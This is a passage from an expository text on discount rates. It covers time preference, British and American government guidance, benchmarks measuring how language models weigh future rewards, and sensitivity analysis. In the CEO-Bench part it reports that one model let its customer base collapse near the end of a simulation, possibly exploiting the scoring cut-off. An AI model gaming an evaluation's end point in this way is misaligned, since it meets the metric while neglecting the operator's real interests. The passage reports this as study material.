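Parfit had replied to an earlier form of this argument that concern for descendants should decline only to a point. A person may care less about a great-great-grandchild than about a child, but should still care about them at least as much as about any stranger. A constant ρ of 1.5% instead reduces descendants' weight to 2% after 250 years, and the weight continues to fall after that. Partiality also justifies withholding help more readily than doing harm, and emitting carbon dioxide does harm. If applied consistently, partiality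 would also lead a planner in Canada to give people in Bangladesh today less weight than Canadians, which DICE does not do.

Critics of pure time preference accept the chance of extinction more readily than any other reason for discounting, and it is Stern's only reason for setting ρ above zero. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the next century, while a risk of 1.5%, Nordhaus's figure, would give it only 22%. Extinction risk can therefore justify Nordhaus's figure only for someone very pessimistic. The risk is a probability rather than a preference about time, and as with the fire risk in the timber program, a fixed rate leaves out the benefit of any policy that reduces it.

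### What experts recommend

*Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, reports a survey of more than 200 economists who had published on discounting. Their most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the average was 1.1%. Their median answer for the risk-free discount rate was 2%. More than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Of the rates used by Stern and Nordhaus, only Stern's falls within that range.

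The experts agreed on the rate much more than on the reasons for it. Their average values of 1.1% for ρ, 1.35 for η and 1.7% for growth give a rate of 3.4% under the Ramsey rule, but the average rate they recommended was 2.3%. Most had evidently considered something besides the formula, such as interest rates. The survey covered only people who publish on discounting, so it records professional opinion among economists and cannot settle an ethical question that philosophers or the public might answer differently.

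### The British rate

Freeman and Groom later had a chance to apply this research. British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, last updated in October 2026) when they propose significant public spending. Its discount rate had been 3.5% since 2003. In 2025 some of those consulted on the guidance complained that this rate unfairly disadvantaged long-term schemes, and the Treasury commissioned the two economists to review it.

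Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, set out where the old rate came from and what they would change.

| Component | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Result before any addition for risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
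| Addition for risk | 1% (catastrophes) | 1% (risk of the project) |
| Discount rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The 2% growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, which Freeman and Groom considered out of date. But their higher η almost cancels the effect of slower growth, since 1.25 × 1.5% is 1.875%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the new adjustment for disasters. A society that might suffer a deep depression has a reason to save, so it should value a guaranteed future benefit more highly. Freeman and Groom did not treat the formula as exact. They raised the rate from 1.875% to 2% because inflation-protected government bonds yielded about 2%, and because their own survey and the practice of other countries supported the change.

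Pure time preference is therefore only a sixth of the final rate, and it did not change. Freeman and Groom note that some ethical views require it to be zero and that there is little good evidence on what society prefers.

The government lowered the headline rate to 3% in autumn 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. The change can decide a close case. A flood barrier that costs £100 million now and prevents £270 million of damage in 30 years has benefits worth £96 million today at 3.5% and £111 million at 3%.

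The old guidance lowered the rate to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5% and 2.25% for those periods. A benefit of £1 billion in 100 years is worth £51 million today on the old schedule and £78 million on theirs. They also proposed a much lower schedule, starting at 1.5%, for projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparations. On that schedule, the same benefit is worth £339 million.

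Like Cowen and Parfit, Freeman and Groom want the discount rate to account for fewer things. The old guidance set a special rate of 1.5% for health, reasoning that a year of healthy life does not lose value as people get richer. They would instead let the monetary value of health grow by about 2% a year and discount it at the same rate as everything else. Under the old 3.5% rate, the two methods give almost the same answer, because subtracting 2% growth leaves a net rate of about 1.5%. Their method makes the assumption about health explicit, so others can check it.

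A lower discount rate also makes distant costs look larger. In September 2026 the opposition MP Priti Patel asked whether the government would recalculate the present value of its payments under a treaty with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The reply in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) was that the value of the payments had not changed. The sums Britain would pay each year had not changed, but their present value rises when the discount rate falls.

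Since 2009 Britain has based its carbon values on the cost of meeting its emissions targets, not on the damage each tonne does. In 2021 it valued a tonne emitted in 2020 at £241, with a range from £120 to £361. This method avoids the dispute over discounting when pricing carbon, but whoever sets the targets still has to decide how much later people matter.

### The American reversal

US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on regulation from the White House budget office, OMB. The 2003 version had them use a 3% discount rate, to reflect how people trade present consumption against later consumption, and a 7% rate, the return on private investment before tax. The 7% rate was included because a rule may cause businesses to invest less, and society then loses what those investments would have earned.

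In November 2023 OMB replaced the 3% and 7% discount rates in its 2003 guidance with a single rate of 2%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that default rates for long-term effects declined gradually from 2%, reaching 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. The new guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but in January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 called for its withdrawal. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes the return to the 2003 guidance and its two rates.

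A benefit a century from now is worth about 120 times as much at 2% as at 7%, so the return to the old guidance can reduce its value to almost nothing. Agencies report results at both rates, so officials can emphasise either. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* uses only 7% for the running total of regulatory costs and savings that the same order requires. A yearly cost of $200 million that begins in 2027 counts as $163 million in 2024 terms.

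Some specialists also criticized the 2023 rate. *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reviews the comments of the nine experts whom the government consulted and finds that most thought the changes to discounting ill-advised. This is one reader's summary of nine people, and the median of 2% in the much larger survey by Drupp and colleagues supports the 2023 rate. But the two groups were answering different questions. A risk-free rate of 2% may be right for a benefit that is certain and still be too low for a rule whose benefits are risky or which displaces private investment.

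OMB publishes another set of rates each year that is easy to confuse with the ones for regulation. For 2026 they run from 3.4% over three years to 4.1% over thirty, before subtracting inflation. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) restricts them to uses such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building, and excludes analyzing regulations or weighing the costs and benefits of public investment.

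American carbon values changed even more than the discount rates. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340, using near-term discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%. In January 2025 another executive order disbanded the group that had set common values for all agencies and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas damage except where a law requires it. An agency that follows this instruction leaves the damage out of its calculation, which has the same effect as an infinitely high discount rate.

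## How language models weigh the present against the future

A government that discounts at 3% chose that rate and can revise it, but nobody sets such a rate for a language model's advice or choices. The discount factor used in training, which is usually 1, applies to the tokens of a response, not the years of a user's life. If someone asks a chatbot whether to sell a house now or in five years, the weight its answer gives to those years comes from its training text and feedback. Training on feedback that users give within seconds, as in the GPT-4o update, could lower that weight without any developer deciding to do so.

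Researchers have to infer the weight a language model gives the future from its choices. They usually borrow a method from experiments on people, asking the model to choose between a sum now and a larger sum later, and varying the larger sum until the choice changes. If a model turns down $104 in a year for $100 today but accepts $106, its discount rate is between 4% and 6% a year. Repeating this for several delays gives a curve showing how much the model discounts money at each delay.

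### Implied interest rates of 16 models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The prompt told the model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its choice. The later sum ranged from $100.10 to $105 for the one-month delay and from $111 to $250 for the five-year delay. The researchers asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of those runs, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

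The researchers then searched for the annual interest rate, between 0% and 20%, that best matched all of a model's choices. At 5%, for example, a consistent chooser accepts any sum above $105.13 in a year and refuses anything below it. The reliability score is 1 minus the average gap between the model's choices and those of a consistent chooser at the best-matching rate. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, and a perfectly consistent one would score 1.

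A separate test checked whether the models could do the arithmetic. The prompt gave the user's interest rate, from 1% to 20%, and offered sums just above or below the break-even point. The last column of the table shows how often each model chose correctly. The third column shows the sum in five years that would be worth as much as $100 now at the implied rate.

| Model | Implied interest rate | Equal to $100 now, in five years | Reliability | Correct when told the rate |
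|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $121 | 0.95 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | $122 | 0.94 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | $123 | 0.94 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | $128 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | $128 | 0.90 | 94% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | $130 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | $131 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | $132 | 0.82 | 98% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | $134 | 0.88 | 97% |
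| GPT-4o | 6.7% | $140 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | $140 | 0.91 | 99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | $141 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | $145 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | $145 | 0.88 | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | $176 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | $177 | 0.80 | 97% |

None of these rates is extreme. The timber program would let the trees grow at any of them, because it fells the trees only when the discount rate reaches almost 15% a year. But the differences would matter in closer cases. A user choosing between $100 now and $150 in five years would get the answer "wait" from most of these models and "take the $100" from two of them.

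Newer models tended to be more reliable, but not always more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest, had almost the highest discount rate. It was especially impatient over one month, which Fish and colleagues think may reflect the trouble of arranging a later payment. If waiting for $100 is worth the trouble only for at least an extra dollar, the implied rate is about 12% a year over one month but only 0.2% a year over five years, a difference that a single fitted rate doesn't show.

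Fish and colleagues also added a user's name to the prompt, trying 36 names on six models. The choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the implied rate, and the name had no significant effect overall. The names came from an earlier study of discrimination and suggested different genders and races. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave significantly different rates by group, in its case by gender. (The paper gives the delay in this test as one month in one place and one year in another.)

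However, a name is a small change and gives the model little information about what the user needs. The prompt also asks for a choice on a user's behalf, so a rate of 5% may reflect what the model has learned about returns on savings. Fish and colleagues see their scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether the rates apply in other situations. The test with a stated rate is more immediately useful, because an operator who knows what rate a user wants can put it in the prompt, and the model will nearly always apply it correctly to simple choices like these.

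### Other questions give other rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of language models' discount curves. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the delayed sum that a model would be as likely to choose as the $1,000. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The larger the model, the better the hyperbolic curve fitted and the worse the exponential one did, though the researchers excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

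Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of a model's discount curve is not enough to establish that, because the weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.1 per month gives a dollar five years away a weight of only 0.14, while an exponential curve at 5% a year gives it 0.78. The experiment also could not detect the changes of plan that hyperbolic discounting can cause, because one of the two sums was always available immediately.

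Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four models a 27-question survey that psychologists use to measure discounting in people. The two Qwen3 models, one Gemini model and one Claude model had discount rates (k) between 0.0016 and 0.0025 a day, compared with 0.013 for ordinary participants in an earlier human study. At the human rate, $100 in 60 days is worth $56 now, while at 0.0016 it is worth $91. The paper describes the models as discounting three to eight times less steeply than people, but the figure of three comes from a Qwen3 model told to answer as a heroin user. Without that instruction, the range is five to eight.

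These models look patient only when compared with people. With k at 0.0016, a model would take $100 now over anything less than $129 in six months. That $129 is more than the largest six-month sum in EconEvals, where the Claude models' implied rates meant that $103 to $106 would have been enough. The same family of models appears to require at least five times as much interest in the first test as in EconEvals.

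The survey uses smaller sums, which may explain part of the gap. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. In their own experiments, they measure how far a model's choices move between a prompt that stresses the future and one that stresses the present, and call this the manipulability of its time orientation. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future, but adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were advising. A prompt could easily lead such an assistant to favour later rewards in general, and the assistant could still misjudge how patient a particular user wants to be.

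Rios-Sialer and colleagues then checked the survey results with a more direct method. They kept the immediate sum fixed and raised the later one until the model changed its answer or the later sum reached 20 times the immediate one. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had a median k of 0.018, seven times its survey value and higher than the human figure. When it reasoned first, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that the money would provide "immediate access". In another run, playing a heroin user, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". The larger Qwen3-8B changed its answer more readily when it reasoned, so reasoning did not have a consistent effect.

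*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports disordered choices. Anyone who discounts in the normal way becomes more willing to wait as the extra money increases and less willing as the delay increases, but most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern. This contrasts with the high reliability scores in EconEvals. The two studies used different sums and prompts, and a model that answers one set of questions consistently evidently won't always do so on another.

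### Choosing with a deadline

Preferences about money aren't right or wrong, so it is hard to call any of these rates a mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a deadline. They asked 30 models to choose between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. If the money is needed within one, two or five years, only the smaller investment pays in time, however patient the investor is. Each model answered 960 versions of the question, which varied the deadline, the sums, the order of the options and the description of the situation.

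The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year investment.

| Model | One-year deadline | Two-year deadline | Five-year deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 88% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 looks undecided only because, with these deadlines, it nearly always chose the option listed first. Reversing the order reversed its answer in at least 94% of cases. The original Qwen3-4B did worse than chance because it kept choosing the larger sum, which would come years too late, over the smaller one it could use. This is the opposite mistake to felling the trees early.

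In 95% to 100% of cases, several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the investment that could pay by the deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models followed a crude rule of taking the short-term option whenever the deadline was under ten years. Their evidence is that two smaller Claude models began to choose according to the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years. But the larger sum always arrived after ten years, so the crude rule and correct reasoning give the same answers for the deadlines in the table. A test in which the larger sum arrived after seven years and the deadline was eight years would distinguish them, because correct reasoning would allow the larger sum and the crude rule would reject it.

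The questions without a deadline also test the implied interest rates. Waiting for the $100,000 equals earning about 18% a year, so a model that discounts at 5% should always wait. GPT-5.4 waited in only 62.5% of cases, although the earlier GPT-5 had an implied rate of 4.9% in EconEvals. GPT-5.4 may have allowed for the risk that a ten-year investment fails, or it may be less patient than GPT-5. In either case, a rate measured on guaranteed sums of about $100 is a poor guide to a choice about a large investment.

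### Shifting the preference inside one model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choice between short-term and long-term options. The model processes text through 36 layers in sequence. The researchers copied internal activity from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. Using this and other methods, they traced the preference mainly to the second half of the layers, with a particularly strong effect at layer 24.

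They then added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would turn an even chance into 77%. Stronger steering made the text worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that a pattern learned from general short-term and long-term answers also affects advice on whether to take money now or later. Steering moves a model's answers in a chosen direction without making them consistent. If a model picks whichever option is listed first, making it more patient would not get it to take the deadline into account.

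### Spending now to earn later

An agent that runs a business makes many connected choices and has to stick to a plan for it to work. If it has a 1% chance of giving up at each of 20 steps, it will give up before the end 18% of the time. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, tested this persistence with a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had to decide again each minute for about 20 simulated minutes.

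The model waited for the larger reward in 75.9% of 19,200 runs, and about half of the failures came at the first decision. But most runs gave the model a character to play, such as a child who craves sweets, and these characters strongly affected the result. When the model had no assigned age or appetite, it waited in nearly all runs. The 75.9% therefore mostly reflects how the model plays impatient characters. Requiring the model to question itself before each decision made it more likely to give in, so extra deliberation does not reliably prevent impatience.

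Unlike waiting for a promised treat, investing also requires a judgement about what the investment will earn. In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), models trade resources and bid for productive assets in a board game that counts only final holdings, with no discounting. A good player buys productive assets early and turns their output into points later. Feng and colleagues describe agents that instead conserved resources, making choices that looked sensible each turn but left them with little production at the end. These are selected examples, mostly from models released in 2025. The agents also misjudged what things were worth, in one case giving three units of a resource for something worth one, so their failure to invest doesn't necessarily mean that they cared too little about later turns.

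*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had eleven models allocate a company's resources over 132 simulated months. Only 16% of the runs lasted to the end, and larger models did not reliably do better.

The most detailed evidence comes from *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. Advertising and product development cost money immediately, but the income they bring may take weeks to arrive. Sixteen models had three attempts each.

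| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | not reported |

Only the first three models ended any run with more money than they started with, and none did as well as a program that followed fixed rules. The comparison slightly favors the program, because the researchers tried many versions of its rules in the simulation and reported the best.

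Claude Opus 4.7's stated choices were a poor guide to how it behaved. In the investment questions without a deadline, it chose the ten-year option 94% of the time, which suggested that it would be willing to invest as a manager. In that role, however, it soon settled into cutting spending, waiting and protecting its cash, and even its best run lost 93% of the money.

This does not show that the model had a low discount factor, because an agent may also decline to invest when it cannot tell which investments will pay or is avoiding the risk of bankruptcy. Chen and colleagues found support for poor foresight. When they asked agents to predict their cash four weeks ahead, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than three models that went bankrupt in every run. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less than it started with,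 so the difficulty of looking 500 days ahead cannot be the whole explanation.

The score counts only cash on day 500, so customers who would have kept paying after that day add nothing to it. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base fall to zero by day 420 and still achieved the second-best result. This may partly be a response to the cut-off, like emptying a reservoir at the end of a planning window, though in a real company it would look like neglect of the future.

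The software around a model also affects its results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse when they ran inside their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. A result in a business simulation therefore applies only to the combination of model and software tested, just as an implied interest rate applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

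*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models in a similar way. Six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. Net income depends on skill at trading, pricing and negotiating as well as on willingness to invest, so we can't tell from this ranking how much weight either model gives to later income.

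An experimenter could separate these causes by telling the agent what each investment will earn and when. If it then invests, its earlier caution came from poor forecasting. If it still refuses, the experimenter could remove the risk of bankruptcy, and only a refusal after that would point to impatience.

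## Testing whether a decision depends on the parameter

People often argue about a discount rate without checking whether it changes the decision. The timber program from the first section gives the same answer, to wait, at 3%, 5% and 10%, so an owner doesn't need to choose between those rates. Sensitivity analysis means recomputing a result under other parameter values to see how far it depends on them. It can take three runs of a model or many thousands, and methods that use fewer runs sometimes make a parameter seem unimportant when it does affect the result.

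### Trying a few values

The simplest test is to rerun the calculation with a few other values of the parameter. *Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (Belaia, 2019) does this with a version of the DICE climate model in which the planner can also take carbon dioxide out of the air and cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

| Pure time preference | Year of net-zero emissions | Peak warming | Peak carbon removal (billion tonnes a year) |
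|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2102 | 2.1°C | 41 |
| 1.5% (default) | 2142 | 3.1°C | 55 |
| 3% | 2183 | 3.9°C | 59 |

Changing the time preference moves the date of net-zero emissions by 81 years but doesn't change the order of the measures. In every run, the planner starts reflecting sunlight before it removes more carbon than the world emits. A government therefore has to take a position on time preference to know when to reach net zero, but it may not need to if it only wants to know which technology it will need first.

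Belaia also changed other assumptions, including the size of the side effects of reflecting sunlight. When these were a tenth as large, net zero moved to 2230, a longer delay than the higher time preference caused. We can't conclude from this that side effects matter more than time preference, because side effects were divided by ten while time preference was doubled.

### Switching values

An analyst can also set the values of two options equal and solve for the parameter. The result is the switching value, at which the recommended decision changes. For the timber it is just under 15% a year. For the British flood barrier, which costs £100 million and prevents £270 million of damage 30 years from now, it is about 3.4%. Two officials who favour rates of 2% and 3% can agree to build the barrier without settling their dispute, because both rates are below the switching value.

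A switching value usually depends on other parameters. The online service with ten hours of work a week earns 7 a week if it spends three of them on upkeep. If it drops upkeep, it earns 10 in the first week, and then trust and earnings fall by a fraction d every week. The two plans are worth the same when

$$\frac{7}{1-\gamma} = \frac{10}{1-(1-d)\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma^* = \frac{3}{3+7d}$$

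Upkeep is the better plan at any γ above γ*.

| Weekly loss of trust d | Switching value γ* | Effective horizon at γ* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.682 | 3.1 weeks |
| 10% | 0.811 | 5.3 weeks |
| 5% | 0.896 | 9.6 weeks |
| 3% | 0.935 | 15.3 weeks |
| 2% | 0.955 | 22.4 weeks |

The slower the damage, the higher the discount factor γ has to be for the program to avoid it. An owner who believes that trust falls by 10% a week would consider γ = 0.85 safe, but if trust actually falls by 5% a week, the program drops upkeep at that setting.

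A switching value is easy to overlook on a graph of the best plan's value. At d = 5%, both plans are worth 67 when γ reaches γ*, so the line has no jump there, even though the service's long-run earnings jump from nothing to 7 a week. An analyst therefore has to record which plan is best at each γ, as well as its value.

### Plans that come back

Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood's 1966 work with dividing γ's range into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the best achievable value changes smoothly within each interval.

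A scan of values for the discount factor γ can miss an interval where a different policy is best if the same policy is best on both sides of it. In the three-option example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, the immediate payment is best when γ is below 0.25 or above 0.5, but not in between. An analyst who tries 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 gets the same plan each time and may conclude that γ doesn't matter.

The same thing can happen with public projects. Suppose a mine costs £100 million to open, earns £470 million in year 20 and needs a £480 million clean-up in year 40. It is worth opening at any discount rate between about 2% and 6%. Above 6%, the earnings are discounted too heavily to cover both costs. Below 2%, the clean-up is discounted so little that the two costs exceed the earnings. An official who tests only 1% and 7% gets the answer "no" twice, although at 3% the answer is "yes".

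To check whether a scan could miss a switch between two plans, the analyst subtracts one plan's rewards from the other's, step by step, and counts how often the difference changes sign. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of switching values cannot exceed this count. Dropping upkeep earns more in the first weeks and less from then on, so the sign changes once and there is at most one switching value. The mine has a cost, then a gain, then another cost. The sign changes twice, so there may be two switching values, and a scan could miss the interval between them.

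When the sign changes more than once, solving for the switching values is safer than scanning. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, the first two options tie when 1 = 6γ − 8γ², which gives γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5. The first and third tie when 1 = 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9, which has the single solution γ = 0.75, but their ranking is the same on either side of it.

Larger problems have too many pairs of policies to compare. Ten states with two actions each give 1,024 policies and more than half a million pairs. But a policy is best at a given γ exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it, so ten comparisons are enough. The analyst finds the best policy at one γ, solves for the nearest γ at which one of the ten comparisons changes sign, finds the policy that is best just beyond it, and repeats. This method finds even the narrowest interval. But it requires a complete model of the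 problem, so an engineer training a neural network can usually only scan.

### Changing one parameter at a time

When several parameters are uncertain, analysts often change one, reset it, and then change the next. Suppose the owner of the online service starts from γ = 0.95 and d = 5%, but thinks γ could be as low as 0.90 and d as low as 3%.

| γ | d | Value with upkeep | Value without upkeep | Better plan |
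|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 140 | 102.6 | Upkeep |
| 0.90 | 5% | 70 | 69.0 | Upkeep |
| 0.95 | 3% | 140 | 127.4 | Upkeep |
| 0.90 | 3% | 70 | 78.7 | No upkeep |

Lowering both parameters reverses the decision, but an owner who changes one at a time covers only the first three rows and would conclude that neither parameter affects it. Lowering d raises the switching value from 0.896 to 0.935, which is still below 0.95 but now above 0.90.

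The results also depend on how far the analyst moves each parameter. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling*, re-examined a test that William Nordhaus had run on DICE. Nordhaus raised eight inputs, one at a time, by one to six standard deviations. The social cost of carbon was $28.10 before any change, and the table shows its value after changes to each of two inputs.

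| Size of the change | Higher climate sensitivity | Faster productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | $38.07 | $36.07 |
| 2 standard deviations | $46.44 | $48.08 |
| 3 standard deviations | $53.49 | $51.21 |

Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, matters more than productivity growth in the first row, less in the second and more again in the third. Emissions in 2105 changed even less regularly. Raising productivity growth by four standard deviations increased them by 445%, but raising it by six increased them by only 29%. Someone who tested only the largest change would have thought emissions fairly insensitive to productivity growth.

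### Changing everything together

The remedy is to vary all the parameters at once. Testing every combination takes only four runs for two parameters with two values each, but more than two quadrillion for the 51 inputs in the version of DICE that Anderson and colleagues used. Analysts therefore draw combinations at random.

If γ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.90 and 0.95, and d anywhere between 3% and 5%, dropping upkeep is the better plan in about 30% of the combinations. The one-at-a-time test found no cases where it was better. This gives the owner a reason to measure how fast trust falls before deciding whether to cut upkeep.

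Anderson and colleagues ran DICE 10,000 times, varying all its inputs by up to 10% in either direction. The social cost of carbon averaged $27, with a fourfold range from $13 to $55. The range alone does not show which inputs are responsible.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance is a measure of how widely a result spreads around its average. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide it among the inputs. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) defines two of them for each input X_i:

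$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\sim i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Y is the result, and X_∼i is all the inputs except X_i. The first-order index S_i is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X_i alone. The total index T_i is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned the true values of all the other inputs.

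For the online service, with the four cases in the table equally likely, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Score each case 1 if upkeep is better and 0 if it is not. The average is 3/4, and the variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.
2. Average the scores for each value of γ. The result is 1 at 0.95 and 1/2 at 0.90. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so γ alone explains a third of the total.
3. Do the same for d. The averages are 1 at 5% and 1/2 at 3%, so d alone also explains a third.
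4. The last third comes from the interaction, meaning the part of the result that depends on the combination of the two values.
5. Add the interaction to each parameter's own share. Both total indices are two thirds. They sum to more than 1 because each includes the whole interaction.

The owner can use these numbers to decide what to find out. If γ is 0.95, upkeep is better at either value of d, so the owner doesn't need to measure d. The choice depends on d only if γ is 0.90.

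The shares depend on which result the analyst measures. If Y is the difference in value between the two plans instead of the decision, γ explains 70% of the variance, d explains 25% and their interaction explains 5%. An analyst who saw those figures might ignore the interaction, even though the decision changes only when both parameters are low.

They also depend on the range tested for each parameter. If the lower value of γ were 0.94 instead of 0.90, upkeep would win in all four cases, and the decision would have no variance to divide among the parameters. A parameter can therefore appear unimportant because the analyst tested only a narrow range of its values.

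*Deep uncertainty quantification* (Friedl, Kübler and colleagues, 2023) calculated Sobol indices for a climate-economy model with six uncertain parameters. In these preliminary results, most of the variance in the social cost of carbon came from beliefs about climate sensitivity, followed by the size of the damage from warming. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) puts the two shares at roughly 50–70% and 15–25%.

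Time preference can matter more than it did in the analysis by Friedl and colleagues, who varied it only between 1% and 2% but let the damage parameter vary fourfold. Nicholas Stern's 0.1% lies outside their range. When Smith and colleagues compared a much wider spread of discount rates, the social cost of carbon changed by a factor of 68, while uncertainty about the climate changed it by a factor of three to five. The two results are compatible because each study measured the importance of discounting over its own range.

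A sensitivity test can miss the effect of discounting if its inputs leave out the discounting parameters. Nordhaus selected eight inputs, but they did not include time preference or η, the weight on growth in the Ramsey rule. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* covers five uncertainties in DICE, none of which is the discount rate.

When Anderson and colleagues analysed Nordhaus's eight inputs together, interactions between pairs, which one-at-a-time tests cannot detect, accounted for about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in emissions in 2105. When they let all 51 inputs vary, η had by far the strongest influence on total discounted wellbeing. Part of that influence is an artefact, because η appears in the formula for wellbeing and changes the score even if nobody's consumption changes. η ranked fourth in its influence on the best carbon tax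 in 2015, which is closer to a real decision.

They acknowledge that their range of 10% either way was arbitrary. For time preference it runs from 1.35% to 1.65%, which is far narrower than the disagreement among economists. To find out whether a dispute matters, an analyst should use a range that includes the positions people hold.

These methods can also take a lot of computing. For n inputs and a sample size of N, the standard sampling plan for both kinds of index takes N(n + 2) runs. With 51 inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 53,000 runs. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by calculating the indices from the 10,000 random runs they already had. For the most complex climate models, a single solution can take over 100,000 processor hours. Friedl and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the solution for any parameter values, then fitted an even faster approximation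 to the network's results.

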